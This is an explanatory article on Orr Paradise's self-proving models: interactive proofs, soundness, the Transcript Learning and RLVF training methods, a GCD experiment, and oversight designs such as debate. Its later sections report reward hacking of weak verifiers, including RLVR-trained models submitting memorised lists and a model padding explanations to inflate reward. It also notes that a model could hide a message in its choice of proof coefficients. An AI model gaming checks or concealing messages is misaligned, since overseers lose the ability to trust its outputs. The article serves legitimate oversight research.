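# Orr Paradise on models that prove their own correctness

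## Orr Paradise and the definition of a self-proving model

Orr Paradise is a theoretical computer scientist who works on proofs that an algorithm can check, and on training AI models to produce them. He completed his master's degree in 2019 at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, under the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich. His thesis, *Smooth and Strong PCPs*, concerns probabilistically checkable proofs, which a checker tests by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen places. Goldreich credits it with resolving a problem that one of his own earlier papers had left open. Paradise completed his doctorate in 2025 at the University of California, Berkeley, under Shafi Goldwasser and Avishay Tal. His dissertation, *On Proofs and Translation*, has one part on proof systems and another on translation, a subject he also pursues with Project CETI, a non-profit trying to decipher sperm whale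 communication. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Center of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The center's *Our Fellows & Researchers* page lists his subject as self-proving models.

A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a checking algorithm that the answer is right. Paradise, Noga Amit, Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum defined such models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, which they posted in May 2024 and presented that summer at a workshop on human feedback for AI alignment. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

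Amit and colleagues open their paper with Bob, a student who cannot solve an algebra question and puts it to a large language model. The model returns 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, so he can expect about nine in ten of its answers to similar questions to be right, but he can't tell whether this one is. He could ask for an explanation, but a model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer and fail to produce a convincing one for a right answer. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) distinguished two senses of trusting a model. Average-case trust comes from testing the model's accuracy on a sample of inputs. Worst-case trust concerns the specific input and output a user has, and no accuracy score can establish it.

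### Interactive proofs

The remedy comes from complexity theory, where Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. An interactive proof is an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but nobody has reason to trust it. The verifier is an efficient algorithm that sends the prover questions and then accepts or rejects its claim. On the EPFL AI Center's *Postdoctoral Fellows* page, Paradise compares this to a student who has to convince a sceptical teacher through dialogue.

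A standard example shows what the questions add. Two graphs (networks of points joined by links) are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If they are isomorphic, the prover can simply send the relabelling. If they are not, there is no obvious thing to send, and Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, note that nobody knows a general certificate that a verifier could check efficiently. A conversation works where a certificate is missing:

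1. The verifier picks one of the two graphs by a secret coin toss, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result.
2. The prover replies with which graph it came from.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph looks the same whichever one the verifier started from, so any prover can only guess and has a one in two chance of being right. A lying prover's chance of passing 20 independent rounds is below one in a million. Shu and colleagues require the protocols in their benchmark for AI agents to have an error of at most 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. Playing 23 rounds of this game would meet that limit.

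The prover may know the verifier's entire program but must not know its coin tosses, because a prover that could predict the questions could prepare replies to them.

Researchers proved around 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class almost certainly much larger than the class of problems that can be solved quickly. Paradise connects this to AI, reasoning that a weak but trustworthy verifier can establish trust in a stronger party, and that a learned model is a natural candidate for that party. But the theorem allows the honest prover enormous computing power, so it doesn't follow that a trained model could act as the prover for any given problem.

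### Completeness, soundness and Verifiability

Fix a task in which each input x has one correct answer, F(x). A person writes a verifier V for that task and proves, by analysing the program, that it has two properties. The first is completeness, which requires that some honest prover can always get the right answer through:

for every x, Pr[V accepts F(x) from the honest prover] = 1.

The second is soundness, which limits what any prover can do for a wrong answer:

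for every x, every y ≠ F(x) and every prover P, Pr[V accepts y from P] ≤ s.

The number s is the soundness error. In both formulas, the probability comes from the random choices made during the exchange and does not depend on how common each input is.

The model needs a definition of its own. Let μ be the distribution of inputs that users actually bring, and let M be a model that can both produce an answer and reply to the verifier's questions about it. Amit and colleagues define the model's Verifiability as

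ver(M) = Pr[V accepts y from M], where x is a random input from μ and y is M's answer to it.

They call M β-self-proving, for that verifier and that distribution, if ver(M) ≥ β.

| Property | Whose property | Which inputs | Which provers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the verifier's | every input | one honest prover |
| Soundness | the verifier's | every input | all provers |
| Verifiability | the model's | average over μ | the model itself |

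The definition needs Verifiability because completeness guarantees only that a successful prover exists. A trained model will at best resemble that honest prover, and the classical theory gives no general assurance that a nearly honest prover will convince the verifier. A single wrong symbol can make a proof fail. Paradise's master's thesis had dealt with a related difficulty. In a "smooth" proof, the checker reads every position with equal probability, so it will usually miss a few scattered errors and still accept a correct claim. Interactive proofs in general lack this tolerance, so the definition directly measures how often the model succeeds.

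The difference between the rows of the table matters most when the distribution of questions changes. If users start to ask harder questions than those in μ, the model's Verifiability may fall sharply, because it is an average over μ. Users would then see more rejections, but Soundness would not change, and the verifier would still accept each wrong answer with probability at most s.

All of this depends on the verifier being fixed and sound. Several related projects train the verifier alongside the prover, mostly to make a model's outputs easier to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that self-proving models differ by using a manually specified verifier to check each answer at the time of use. This is a strong requirement, because someone must define a correct answer precisely enough to prove a theorem about the program that checks it. Paradise accordingly describes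 his aim as provable correctness "for domains where formal specifications exist".

### What an acceptance is worth

High Verifiability implies high accuracy, by a short argument. Whenever the verifier accepts, the answer is either right or wrong, so

Pr[accept] = Pr[accept and right] + Pr[accept and wrong].

The first term is at most Pr[right]. The second is at most s, because soundness caps the chance of acceptance on every input where the answer is wrong. For a β-self-proving model the left side is at least β, and therefore

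Pr[right] ≥ β − s.

With β = 0.90 and s = 0.01, the model answers at least 89% of inputs correctly. But a model can answer every input correctly and still have a Verifiability of zero, if it replies to the verifier with nonsense. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the answer was wrong, since the answer may have been correct and the proof faulty.

Soundness bounds the probability that the verifier accepts given that the answer is wrong, but a user who has seen the verifier accept wants to know the probability that the answer is wrong given that the verifier accepted. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, the verifier has s = 0.01, and the overall acceptance rate is 60%, then accepted wrong answers make up at most 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2% of all cases. That is at most 0.002 / 0.60, or about 0.33%, of accepted cases, so acceptance is very good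 evidence here that the answer is correct.

If the same verifier checks a model that is right only 1% of the time but always proves its right answers, accepted right answers make up 1% of all cases and accepted wrong answers up to 0.99%, so nearly half of the accepted answers could be wrong. If the model is never right, every accepted answer is wrong, even though soundness still holds. A user who doesn't know the model's error rate can use a looser bound. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is at most s divided by the acceptance rate, which is about 1.7% for the first model. This bound is also an average over inputs, and only the bound on the probability of accepting a wrong answer holds for each input.

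When the verifier rejects, Amit and colleagues suggest that the user either generate another answer or find a better model. Generating again is sensible, but on a question that the model always gets wrong, each attempt has a probability of up to s of being accepted. After k attempts, the chance that at least one wrong answer has been accepted can be close to k × s, while that product is small. With s = 0.01, this chance can reach 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. A soundness error of 1% would therefore soon give little protection in an automated system that keeps sampling until an answer passes.

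Repeating the check on a single answer, by contrast, lowers the risk of accepting a wrong one. If the user runs the whole exchange t times, with fresh random questions, and accepts only when every run accepts, a wrong answer is accepted with probability at most sᵗ. With s = 0.01, three runs lower this bound to one in a million, so a hundred attempts, each checked with three runs, carry a total risk of at most one in ten thousand. *Trust but Verify* (2026) states the same kind of bound for several rounds of questioning, but does not claim it formally when the verifier is a language model, because such a verifier can miss a flawed argument. In the setting of Amit and colleagues, the probabilities can be multiplied because the verifier uses fresh randomness in each run, whatever the prover does between runs.

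Repetition lowers the chance of accepting a wrong answer, but with a trained model as the prover, it also leads to more rejections of right answers. An honest prover passes every time, while a model that proves a particular right answer with probability 0.9 in each independent run will pass three in a row only about 73% of the time.

### A proof system for the greatest common divisor

For their experiments the four authors chose a task with a very simple verifier: finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Given 212 and 159, the right answer is 53. To prove it, the model sends two further integers, the coefficients z₀ and z₁. The verifier accepts a positive answer y only if it passes two tests:

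- y divides both 212 and 159;
- z₀ × 212 + z₁ × 159 = y.

For y = 53, the coefficients 1 and −1 work. The verifier confirms that 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53, and 212 − 159 = 53.

Together, the two tests show that y is the GCD. If y divides both inputs, it is a common divisor, so it can't be larger than the GCD. By the equation, y is also a sum of multiples of the inputs. The GCD divides both inputs, so it divides any such sum, including y, which means y can't be smaller than the GCD. The fact behind the test is called Bézout's identity.

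Suppose a prover sends 51 instead. Dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8, and dividing 159 by 51 leaves 6, so the claim fails the first test whatever the coefficients. The claim that the answer is 1 passes that test, since 1 divides every integer. But z₀ × 212 + z₁ × 159 equals 53 × (4z₀ + 3z₁), which is a multiple of 53 for any integers z₀ and z₁, so it cannot equal 1. No prover, however powerful, can prove either claim.

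The soundness error is therefore exactly zero, so every accepted answer is right and most of the arithmetic in the last few paragraphs is unnecessary. Retrying is harmless, and repeating the check is pointless. A right answer can still fail if the model gets the coefficients wrong, and they are not always as easy to spot as 1 and −1. In Paradise's lecture example, the GCD of 92 and 78 is 2, and the coefficients are −11 and 13.

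This example uses only part of the definition. The prover sends one message, and the verifier asks nothing and tosses no coins, so the exchange is closer to an ordinary certificate than to the graph game above. It tests whether a model can learn to prove its answers, but not whether it can convince a verifier over several rounds of unpredictable questions, which give interactive proofs their extra power.

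### Cheap verifiers and looser notions of correctness

The definition would be trivial without a limit on the verifier's computation. A verifier that solved the problem itself and compared its result with the model's answer would be perfectly complete and sound, but it would make the model unnecessary. Amit and colleagues therefore require checking to take less computation than solving. Their GCD verifier performs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions with remainder, whereas Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find a GCD, repeats a division step until the remainder is zero. The saving is small, and computing a GCD doesn't require a neural network.

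The gap between prover and verifier can be wider for harder problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in close to the time it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. A fast verifier also helps in training, because the learner can run it on very many attempts.

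The 2024 version of the paper assumes for simplicity that each question has one correct answer, and leaves the general case to future work. A later version handles the general case with a loss function ℓ(x, y), between 0 and 1, that measures how wrong the answer y is, and a threshold λ for how much error the user will tolerate. Completeness now covers answers with zero loss, and soundness covers answers with loss above λ. Neither guarantee applies to answers in between, which the verifier may accept or reject. By the same argument as before, a β-self-proving model gives an answer with loss at most λ with probability at least β − s. If a question has several right answers, each has zero loss. If it has no right answer, every output has positive loss, and with λ = 0 the verifier accepts any particular output with probability at most s.

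## How self-proving models are trained and how well it worked

Neural networks are trained with gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would change a numerical score. Training software uses them to nudge every parameter in the direction that raises the score. It can't calculate a gradient through the verifier, because the verifier is ordinary code that reads finished text and returns "accept" or "reject".

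Amit and colleagues get around this by working with probabilities. A language model writes one token (a digit, symbol or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities do change smoothly with the parameters, so training can raise the probability of text that the verifier accepts. The paper has two methods for this, which differ in where the accepted text comes from. Transcript Learning (TL) uses text from outside the model, while Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) uses text the model writes itself.

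### Transcript Learning

A transcript records the answer, the verifier's queries and the prover's replies from one exchange. TL trains a model to reproduce transcripts that the verifier accepted, so someone has to supply these transcripts. If the honest prover is an efficient program, the learner can run it against the verifier on many inputs and save the transcripts. Doubly-efficient proof systems, which have such a prover, exist for broad classes of problems, including every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time with less memory than the input takes up.

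When finding a proof is hard, the learner can sometimes build problems backwards from their solutions. Some cryptographic schemes need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, but it's easy to choose the factors first, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. For instance, 2 × 3 × 7 = 42, and 43 is prime. However, problems produced this way may not resemble the ones users bring, and the model may learn quirks of the construction.

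For each transcript, TL does the following:

1. At every token s that the prover sent, it computes αₛ, the probability that the model gives to that token after seeing everything before it.
2. It computes dₛ, the gradient of log αₛ.
3. It updates the parameters θ by the rule θ ← θ + λ · (∏ αₛ) · (∑ dₛ), where λ is a small step size.

The model uses the verifier's queries only as context and doesn't learn to write them. The product ∏ αₛ is the probability that the model would reproduce the prover's whole side of the exchange. Ordinary imitation training would use the sum alone. Multiplying by the product makes a transcript change the parameters more if the model is already likely to produce it. For ten tokens, the product is about 0.35 if each has probability 0.9 and about 0.001 if each has probability 0.5. Under this rule, a model that starts far from the honest prover therefore learns long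 proofs slowly at first.

The product is there because it makes the mathematics exact. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the average update is the gradient of

A(θ) = Pr[the model's answer and replies match the accepted transcript],

where the model faces the same queries as the honest prover did. Whenever they match, the verifier accepts. A(θ) is therefore never larger than the model's Verifiability, and raising it raises a lower bound on Verifiability.

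A model's Verifiability can be much higher than its agreement with the training transcripts. For 212 and 159, the coefficients (1, −1) prove that the GCD is 53. So do infinitely many other pairs, including (4, −5), since 4 × 212 − 5 × 159 = 848 − 795 = 53. If the training transcript contains (1, −1), a model that sends (4, −5) proves its answer but is counted as disagreeing with the transcript. A model that always found such alternatives would have a Verifiability of 1 and an agreement of 0.

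### The convergence theorem

Amit and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, TL produces a model with an expected Verifiability of at least 1 − ε if it trains on

N ≥ 4 C² B_Norm² B_Lip² / ε²

transcripts. The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of transcripts, with one update for each.
- ε is the shortfall from perfect Verifiability that the user will tolerate.
- C is an upper limit on the number of tokens the prover sends in the whole exchange.
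- B_Lip limits how fast the log-probability of any one token can change as the parameters change.
- B_Norm is the radius, measured from a starting point where all parameters are zero, within which a good enough setting of the parameters exists.

The bound follows from a standard result about gradient ascent with noisy gradients. Each token contributes a gradient of length at most B_Lip, so an update direction has length at most C × B_Lip. After N updates, the expected agreement at the average of the parameter settings along the way is at most B_Norm × C × B_Lip / √N below the best agreement within the radius. Requiring this gap to be at most ε/2 gives the formula. The other ε/2 allows for imperfect agreement at the best setting.

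Doubling the length of the proof or halving ε quadruples the bound on the number of transcripts. This favors proof systems with short messages, though the bound only shows that many transcripts are enough, and real training may need far fewer.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires A(θ) to be concave, which rules out separate peaks where training could get stuck, but neural networks generally don't have this property. Taken literally, the requirement would force A(θ) to be constant. A(θ) is a probability, so it is never negative, and a function that is concave over an entire unbounded parameter space and never negative must be constant. The theorem is therefore nontrivial only if it requires concavity just in a bounded region that contains the path of training.

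It also assumes that some setting of the parameters within the radius reaches an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2. A given network may have no such setting, and for some transcripts no network does. For example, if the source of the transcripts picks at random between two equally likely valid proofs, no model can match it more than half the time, however well the model proves its answers. The theorem is meant to help explain the method under simplified conditions, and it doesn't predict how a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) will behave.

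### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

RLVF needs no transcripts. The model receives an input and answers it. The training program then plays the verifier's part, drawing each query from the verifier's code and collecting the model's reply, and at the end it runs the acceptance test. If the verifier accepts, an update makes every token the model wrote more likely. If the verifier rejects, the program discards the attempt. Amit and colleagues show that the average update is exactly the gradient of Verifiability:

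∇ver(θ) = E[Acc · ∑ dₛ],

where Acc is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. The product from TL has disappeared because the model now generates the transcripts, so likely ones already turn up more often. There is also no lower bound in between, and (4, −5) earns the same reward as (1, −1).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences, inspired RLVF. A program is much easier to consult than a person, but it gives only a single bit of feedback at the end of the exchange, without showing which reply went wrong. A model that never succeeds learns nothing. If one attempt in a million succeeds and each batch holds 2,048 attempts, the model learns something about once in 500 batches. Amit and colleagues therefore propose using TL first to produce a moderately successful model, and then improving it with RLVF.

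Paradise and his colleagues have no convergence theorem for RLVF, which is a policy gradient method, a type that is hard to analyse. Paradise said he was working with Nicolas Flammarion on how many samples RLVF needs.

### Showing the model the working

Proof systems usually keep messages short, which suits a verifier but can make a proof hard to learn. For the GCD, the model has to produce two coefficients that normally take several steps of arithmetic to find. Amit and colleagues therefore add intermediate steps, called annotations, to the training transcripts. The model writes these out before the proof, and a simple program removes them before anything is sent to the verifier.

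The steps come from an extended version of Euclid's algorithm, which also keeps track of how to build each remainder from the two inputs. For 46 and 39 it goes like this:

| Step | Remainder | Coefficient of 46 | Next quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 39 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Result | 1 | −11 | |

The last row gives a GCD of 1 and a first coefficient of −11. The second coefficient is then (1 + 11 × 46) / 39 = 13. Without annotation, the model must write −11 and 13 right after the answer. With a cutoff of three, it writes the top three rows before the coefficients. The annotations come after the answer, so they help the model with the proof but can't help it find the GCD.

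### The GCD experiment

Paradise and his co-authors trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch on only GCD problems. They drew integers up to 10,000 from a distribution weighted towards small numbers, so that a number between 10 and 100 was as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. They wrote the integers in base 210, following earlier work by François Charton on how transformers learn GCDs. They tested the model on 1,000 pairs kept out of training.

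| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| TL | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| TL, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated TL | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point. The differences in Verifiability are much larger. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the gap between the two columns is the share of inputs where the model was right but failed to prove it. With plain TL, the verifier rejected about 40% of answers, and nearly all of those were correct (38.5% of inputs). With annotation, it rejected 4%, of which roughly two-thirds were correct. In his lecture, Paradise gives the annotated model's Verifiability as 96.7% instead of 96.0%, a difference well within the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test.

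The RLVF result is harder to interpret. In the table, RLVF appears to have raised Verifiability from 60.3% to 78.3%. But the text reports a nearly twofold improvement, from 40% to 79.3%, and the caption of the graph of this run puts the starting point at 48%. There was only one RLVF run, so these figures can't be averages over different attempts. RLVF improved the model considerably on any of these figures, but the size of the gain is uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

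The run was also slow, taking a month and four days on one graphics card, whereas each run in the study of annotation lengths took about 75 minutes. Four million iterations at the stated batch size of 2,048 come to about eight billion attempts, about 80 times the number of samples TL used. Annotated TL was faster and better here, but it relied on a program that already computes GCDs and their proofs. RLVF matters most for problems where no such program exists, and this experiment gives little idea of how much compute it would need for them.

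Amit and colleagues also tested whether the annotated models were only writing out the steps of Euclid's algorithm. Such a model would fail whenever a pair of numbers needed more steps than its training annotations had shown. They used 100,000 random pairs to estimate how often each cutoff on the number of annotated steps would be enough, and at every cutoff the trained models proved a larger share of their answers than this estimate. The models therefore do more than copy out the steps. They might still complete the last few steps internally, and the result doesn't show that they would work on much larger numbers.

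The base in which the numbers were written had a smaller effect. Across models trained on 68 different bases, Verifiability was a few percentage points higher for bases with more distinct prime factors. Charton had found the same pattern for correct answers.

### RLVF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In the later version of their paper, Amit and colleagues write that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) implements RLVF. This is a large claim, because RLVR has become a standard way to train reasoning models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term six months after the first paper on self-proving models appeared. It describes a method in which a model attempts a problem and a program checks the result. The model receives a reward of 10 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model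 it started as.

The claim is mostly right as a description of the training loop. Both methods use a model's own attempts to maximise its chance of passing a check. Lambert and colleagues use PPO, a more elaborate algorithm that also makes attempts less likely when they do worse than expected, whereas RLVF ignores failures. In the basic theory, measuring rewards against an expected level only reduces noise in the gradient, without changing its average.

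The claim has little support as history. Lambert and colleagues present RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods: STaR (2022) and TRICE (2023), which use known answers to train a model's reasoning, and reinforcement learning from the results of running code. They also credit VinePPO, which had already used right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics. They don't cite Amit and colleagues. The two groups seem to have developed similar algorithms independently, from shared ideas.

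The more important difference is what the program checks. About half of the roughly 30,000 training problems in *Tülu 3* are mathematics questions, and for these the program compares the model's final number with an answer key. A user with a new question has no answer key, so they can't run this check, and the model hasn't learned to supply a proof instead. RLVR of this kind may well make a model more accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 87.6%. But this is a gain in average-case accuracy and doesn't make the model self-proving.

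The other half of the problems are instructions with a constraint that a program can test without an answer key. The program also works on new inputs, which makes it closer to the verifier in RLVF. But it tests only the constraint, so a poor response can still pass. Lambert and colleagues report cases where training over-optimised for the constraints.

### Training against a weak checker

Paradise told his audience at MIT that, so far, verifiers "have rarely been provably sound". This matters more in training than a checker's error rate might suggest. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and soundness limits how often this can happen. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of the wrong answers in a sample of typical answers. Training then changes which answers are typical, and it rewards every wrong answer that passes, so the checker may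 accept a larger share of wrong answers than it did in the test. A soundness error of 1% would still hold after training because it applies to any prover.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, showed how a weak checker can teach the wrong behaviour. Their task gives a model descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker that only tests whether the rule gives the right labels will also accept a list of the eastbound trains. The researchers therefore retested the same output after renaming all the trains and cars. A real rule still passes this test, but a list of names fails. Shuffling the labels in the graph game similarly prevents the prover from relying on names.

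Models trained with RLVR, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, sometimes submitted such lists, and models trained without it never did. GPT-5-mini used 0 of these shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Because the models differ in many other ways, a training experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one against each checker. The copy trained with the weak checker increasingly passed the first test while failing the second, and the copy trained with the renaming checker did not. All of these results come from one kind of puzzle.

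Weak checkers fail in different ways. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute the true quality of every attempt. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pass this test by citing nearly every feature, in one case naming eight when three were responsible. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

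With a checker that looked only at the final decision, as an answer key does, the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps because nearly every attempt already had the right decision. Its explanations did not improve. Several other imperfect checkers, including a language model acting as judge, did no harm because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in other set-ups, the first checker did harm in all ten runs, though the amount varied.

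Some weaknesses are plain programming errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives as examples a checker that runs only the tests the model can see and one that accepts printed output as evidence that a program works. The paper proposes attacking the checker with many odd inputs before training, which can find such errors but can't prove that none are left.

A model trained with a formal proof checker can earn more reward without proving more programs correct if the reward also counts other things. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs with proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The reward gave partial credit to programs that compiled but did not verify. It rose quickly over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, but according to the paper, this doesn't by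 itself show that the model had become better at verification. Partial credit eases the problem that stalls RLVF, where a model that never succeeds never learns, but it does so by rewarding programs that fail verification.

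## What such proofs can and cannot do for the oversight of AI

Weak verifiers cause problems in training, so the value of self-proving models for oversight depends on how many tasks have a sound verifier. In theory, interactive proofs cover a very wide range of problems, but each problem needs an exact mathematical definition, and most of what people ask AI models to do has no such definition. Amit and colleagues leave which settings are verifiable outside the scope of their paper.

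### Tasks with a formal specification

Mathematics is the clearest case. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq, a person states a theorem in a formal language and a program checks every step of a proposed proof. If that program has no bugs, it never accepts a proof of a false statement, so its soundness error is zero, as in the GCD example. Amit and colleagues therefore count existing theorem-proving models as self-proving models for particular proof systems, including models that write proofs in Lean, Coq and Metamath, and AlphaGeometry (2024), which proves olympiad geometry problems. Paradise plans to work with Thomas Bourgeat on self-proving models for specialised languages based on Lean.

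Software can have a sound verifier too, if someone specifies what the program should do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so a model could give a valid proof of correctness for a useless program. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Mathematics has the same problem, because a formal theorem may not match the informal claim behind it, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out. Someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it captures what they want, which is worthwhile only when the specification is much shorter than the program.

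Because soundness holds even against a deceptive prover, a user who wants only a correct GCD doesn't need to know the model's aims. But the guarantee covers only one answer to one question. A model that proves its code correct may still misuse the access it is given for another task. It can also withhold proofs, because soundness doesn't require a prover to cooperate. Even an accepted proof could in principle contain a hidden message, since the GCD verifier accepts infinitely many pairs of coefficients for the same answer and the model could encode the message in its choice of pair.

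Many tasks have no specification. *How to Avoid Debate* takes the example of training a model to write long legal contracts. A contract is correct if every passage in it is correct, which only human judgment can decide, so a verifier's designer has no function F(x) to prove a theorem about. A lawyer could read each contract in full, but paying for that for every training label would be far too expensive. This is an instance of what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of how weaker or slower overseers can check work they couldn't do or fully inspect themselves.

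Two other designs try to reach such tasks by changing who does the checking.

| Design | Who checks | Protection against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-proving model | a fixed program | a proved bound for every input and every prover |
| Prover–verifier game | a trained model | measured performance, usually without a proved bound for the trained verifier |
| Debate | a judge who hears two opposing models | a proved bound, if the judge is reliable and one debater is honest and able enough |

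### Verifiers that learn

In prover–verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, two neural networks train together. The verifier earns reward for correct decisions, and the prover earns it for convincing the verifier. The hope is that training will reach an equilibrium, where neither network can gain by changing its strategy alone, and that this equilibrium will be a complete and sound proof system.

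Whether a prover network and a verifier network end up with a working proof system depends partly on which chooses its strategy first. If both choose at once, they can reach an equilibrium that proves nothing, in which the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores it. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, since the verifier learns nothing from nonsense and the prover's messages would be ignored even if they improved. In his MIT lecture, Paradise explains how this works for single-message proofs. If the verifier commits to its strategy first, the equilibria correspond to complete and sound proof systems.

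Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that this correspondence depends on restrictions that Anil and colleagues placed on the two players' strategies. Without them, there is a problem for which a valid proof system exists, but being at an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof system to be valid. They propose protocols with more rounds of questions, some with a second prover. They also consider training the verifier to reduce its worst error instead of its average error, though in practice the worst error can be measured only on the available labelled examples.

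They use a learned verifier because they think hand-written ones won't scale. They have in mind programming tasks whose requirements mix written instructions with unstated knowledge of the world, and they assume that specifying these requirements formally is impractical. There is some evidence that the approach helps. They report that Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model acting as verifier became more robust to adversarial attacks during training. Time-pressed human raters also found the resulting solutions easier to check. But robustness to the attacks in an experiment is much weaker than soundness, since a stronger prover may find a kind of argument that the verifier has never encountered.

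### Debate and computations that consult an oracle

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposing claims before a judge. If one model claims that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are acceptable and the other replies that clause 417 is not, a lawyer can settle the dispute by reading that one clause instead of all 1,000. This works only if the second model can find a bad clause and has a reason to point it out.

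Complexity theorists would call the lawyer an oracle, meaning a source of answers that a computation can query but not inspect. A large database such as the web can also serve as an oracle. A result about proofs "relativizes" if it still holds when everyone involved can consult an oracle. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

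The classical theorem about single-prover proofs does not carry over when the verifier has to consult an oracle, such as a lawyer. Its proof turns a logical formula into a polynomial, with 0 standing for false and 1 for true. The verifier then catches lies by testing the polynomial at random values, such as 17, where a false claim is very unlikely to hold by accident. A lawyer can judge whether a clause is acceptable, but there is no polynomial for that judgment that the verifier could test at 17. Debate doesn't require such a test, so its guarantee still holds when an oracle is added. The GCD verifier and a proof checker for Lean are unaffected because neither needs an oracle.

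Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies random oracles, whose answers to different questions are independent of each other. It proves that for some computations, no verifier working with a single prover can check the result using far fewer queries than the computation has steps. Interaction doesn't help, and neither does assuming that the prover has limited computing power. The contract shows why. If one clause in 1,000 is bad, the other clauses give no hint of where it is, so a lawyer who reads 100 clauses at random will miss it 90% of the time.

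### Spot-checking with a single prover

Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi replied to the objection in *How to Avoid Debate*, which they released in July 2026. They show that a single prover is enough if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every oracle query and its answer.
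2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
3. It gives a short proof that the computation, using the recorded answers, reaches the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries of the record at random and puts those queries to the oracle itself.
5. It accepts if the short proof is valid and all the sampled answers match.

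If at most a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong, the result is still right, by robustness. If more are wrong, each sampled entry has a chance greater than ε of exposing the prover. In that case, with ε = 1% and 200 samples, the chance that the verifier sees no wrong answer is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,400 samples, it falls below one in a million. These bounds don't depend on the length of the record, so they are the same for 10,000 answers as for a million.

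The fingerprint makes this protocol efficient but weakens the guarantee, because a prover with unlimited computing power could forge a record that matches it. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against unlimited provers, but these need more rounds and more work from the verifier. Another of their protocols needs only one query and no robustness, provided the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no known way to do the same for human judgment.

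Robustness is desirable when people supply the answers, since a result that one careless reader could overturn is of little use. Chen and colleagues suggest creating it through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But this does little for their contract example. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, and the contract passes only if every clause has a majority in its favour. Changing three of the 5,000 answers can flip one clause and so the whole verdict. The computation is therefore robust only for ε below 0.06%, and 2/ε comes to more than 3,300 judgments. One person reading every clause would make only 1,000.

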